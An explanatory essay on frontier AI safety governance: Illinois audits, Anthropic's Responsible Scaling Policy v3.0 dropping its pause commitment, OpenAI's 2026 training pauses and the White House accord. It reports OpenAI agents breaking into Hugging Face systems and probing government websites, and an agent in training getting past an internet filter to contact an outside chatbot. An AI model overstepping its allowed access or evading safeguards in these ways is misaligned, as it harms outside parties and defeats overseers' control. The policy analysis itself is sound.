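Illinois adds an audit requirement. Auditors must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflicts, and the developer must publish a redacted version of their report, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. But the audits test whether companies comply with their own standards, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out. An auditor should report a failure if a developer promises to test for five dangers and tests for only four, while a developer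 that promises to test for two and does so would pass. The law could therefore encourage developers to promise less, although their frameworks would be public, so customers and journalists could compare them.

The European code contains a more demanding flexible duty. Its safety chapter spells out what the AI Act requires of the most capable models, as Williams and Freund (2026) note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Developers who sign it commit to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable (systemic risks are large-scale risks to society). They choose the criteria themselves, but must set them out and assign responsibility for managing the risks. The AI Office could then ask who was responsible for a bad decision, although the code does not require that person's signature before release.

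### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, has moved from something close to a rule towards a standard. Under the first version, from September 2023, if a model gained a named dangerous capability, such as helping people with basic scientific training to make biological weapons, Anthropic would need a matching set of protections.

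Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) specified what would happen if those protections were not ready. If a model in training was as capable as one that needed stronger security, the company would "pause training" until that security was in place. The company might also have to withdraw a released model or delete a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works.

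Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped this commitment. Anthropic now promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. One is when it clearly leads its competitors, though it may stop delaying once it no longer believes its lead is significant. The other is when it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained catastrophic risk and Anthropic has not yet matched them. If a rival with weak safeguards were two months behind, neither commitment would require a delay. For future models, the policy replaces lists of controls, which it calls "overly rigid", with a recommendation that developers make a "strong argument" for safety.

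Under both versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the company has assessed the risks adequately and may go ahead. Version 3.0 also requires approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, when the case for proceeding depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. Anthropic kept and slightly extended the rule about who decides, but it loosened the limits on what they may decide, which had given them a reason to refuse.

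Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement of version 3.0. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped, and some protections that later models might need were beyond any single company. In the policy itself, Anthropic adds that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

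The ambiguity is real. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote on its policy updates page that the assessments needed to rule out one research threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 were "more subjective than we would like". But under version 2.2, Anthropic already had to treat a model as having crossed the threshold if it could not show otherwise. Ambiguity alone therefore does not explain why the company dropped the pause. Competition is a better explanation, because a cautious reading of the threshold would have made a costly pause more likely.

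Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, point out that the old commitment was never absolute, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They also say the old policy gave the company a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could force it to stop. A law with the same threshold would create the same incentive unless someone outside the company judged when a model had crossed it.

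They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise to pause would have attracted scrutiny, but Anthropic may avoid it by admitting high risk in a published report and defending the release there. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own commitments without publishing risk reports like those Anthropic now promises every three to six months. On balance, they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company would not keep.

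Other critics cared more about trust. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments", although he thought it better to say so than to break them silently. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company.

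Anthropic has since clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. A later version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* states that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its commitments do not cover. Outsiders would find it hard to show that the company had not strongly considered a pause.

### OpenAI's pauses and the White House accord

OpenAI paused some training in 2026, even though apparently no fixed limit required it to. In July its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

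OpenAI's September pause was broader. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

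In both cases the company stopped because of what its agents had done, not because a model had reached a level of ability set in advance. That supports the defenders of flexible judgment, who can say the company recognised a danger its rules had not described. But the August pause came after the attack on Hugging Face. The incidents also show the limits of requiring approval only before release, since agents can reach outside systems during training or testing.

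The decision to resume training is a better candidate for an approval rule. OpenAI's condition for resuming was its own confidence, a flexible standard that the company itself judges. A law could require a named executive, before training resumes, to sign a statement explaining what went wrong, what the company changed and how it tested the change. The executive might still be wrong, but a regulator would have specific claims to examine if the same failure happened again.

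President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In June the president had also ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. The accord came as concern about the safety of AI models and calls for regulation grew, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The law firm regards the accord as a step towards lighter regulation.

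Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do, and stop them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

An outsider could check whether a company has appointed a committee and an auditor, but whether the controls are "robust" is a matter of judgment, and the accord sets no common test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The accord also does not require the board committee to approve a training run or a release. If the committee learned of a serious problem and asked for a repair, the company could still release the model the next day without breaking any term of the accord.

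The signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. If Congress codified them, giving the committee the power to refuse a release would matter more than repeating the word "robust".

### Whether principles should come before rules

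*From Principles to Rules* defends the order that the accord's signatories envisage, but with a stronger start. It recommends that governments first require developers to follow high-level principles, with regulators supervising them closely and quickly building expertise. The law should then probably become more rule-based as knowledge grows. This recommendation is based on the assumptions that the risks are still poorly understood, that many safety practices are immature and that developers are best placed to improve them. A detailed rule written too early could make companies spend money on the wrong test and give them little reason to invent a better one.

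Regulators need not move from principles to rules for every safety practice at once. *From Principles to Rules* considers nine practices separately, including model testing, security and sharing information with governments. A regulator might set a deadline for reporting incidents now and leave the choice of tests for dangerous biological capabilities open for years. The state laws roughly follow this pattern.

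The American laws mostly lack the close supervision that the proposal includes. If regulators only receive documents, they may never learn enough to write good rules. New York's law comes closest to providing a way to turn principles into rules, because it gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to make rules, as Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The office could study a year of incident reports and then define how soon a developer must investigate suspicious behaviour. That would close the gap in the 72-hour deadline without new legislation.

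Critics of starting with principles can object that fixed limits are hardest to adopt when they begin to matter. In 2023, promising not to train a future model without strong security cost a company almost nothing because the model did not exist yet. If a finished model could earn $20 million a day, delaying it for three months would cost about $1.8 billion. Its developer would then have a strong reason to argue that the limit is crude, and may persuade legislators who worry about foreign competition.

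Events so far partly support this objection. Anthropic revised its commitment before reaching the levels that would have required the hardest safeguards. New York's legislators weakened the RAISE Act before it took effect. The original bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. MultiState reports that the final version lowered the fines and does not require outside audits. But these changes also had other causes. Anthropic doubted that any company could meet the highest security requirements alone, and New York wanted its law to match California's more closely.

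A limit set early can also fail to specify what it requires. Anthropic's first policy left its later safety levels largely undefined because nobody knew what they should contain. A legislature that had copied those levels into law in 2023 would have required developers to adopt protections that nobody had yet specified.

Procedures are easier to fix early because they depend less on knowing what a safe model looks like. Illinois passed its audit requirement in July 2026 but does not apply it until 2028, so legislators could agree to it before any company had to pay for an audit. A legislature could similarly delay a rule requiring someone independent of the product team to approve each major release and each restart after a serious incident. Williams and Freund suggest a voluntary version, in which Anthropic's board would have to approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability.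 The board would still have to judge whether the model was safe enough, and the rule would need a less ambiguous measure of ability than the thresholds Anthropic found hard to apply.
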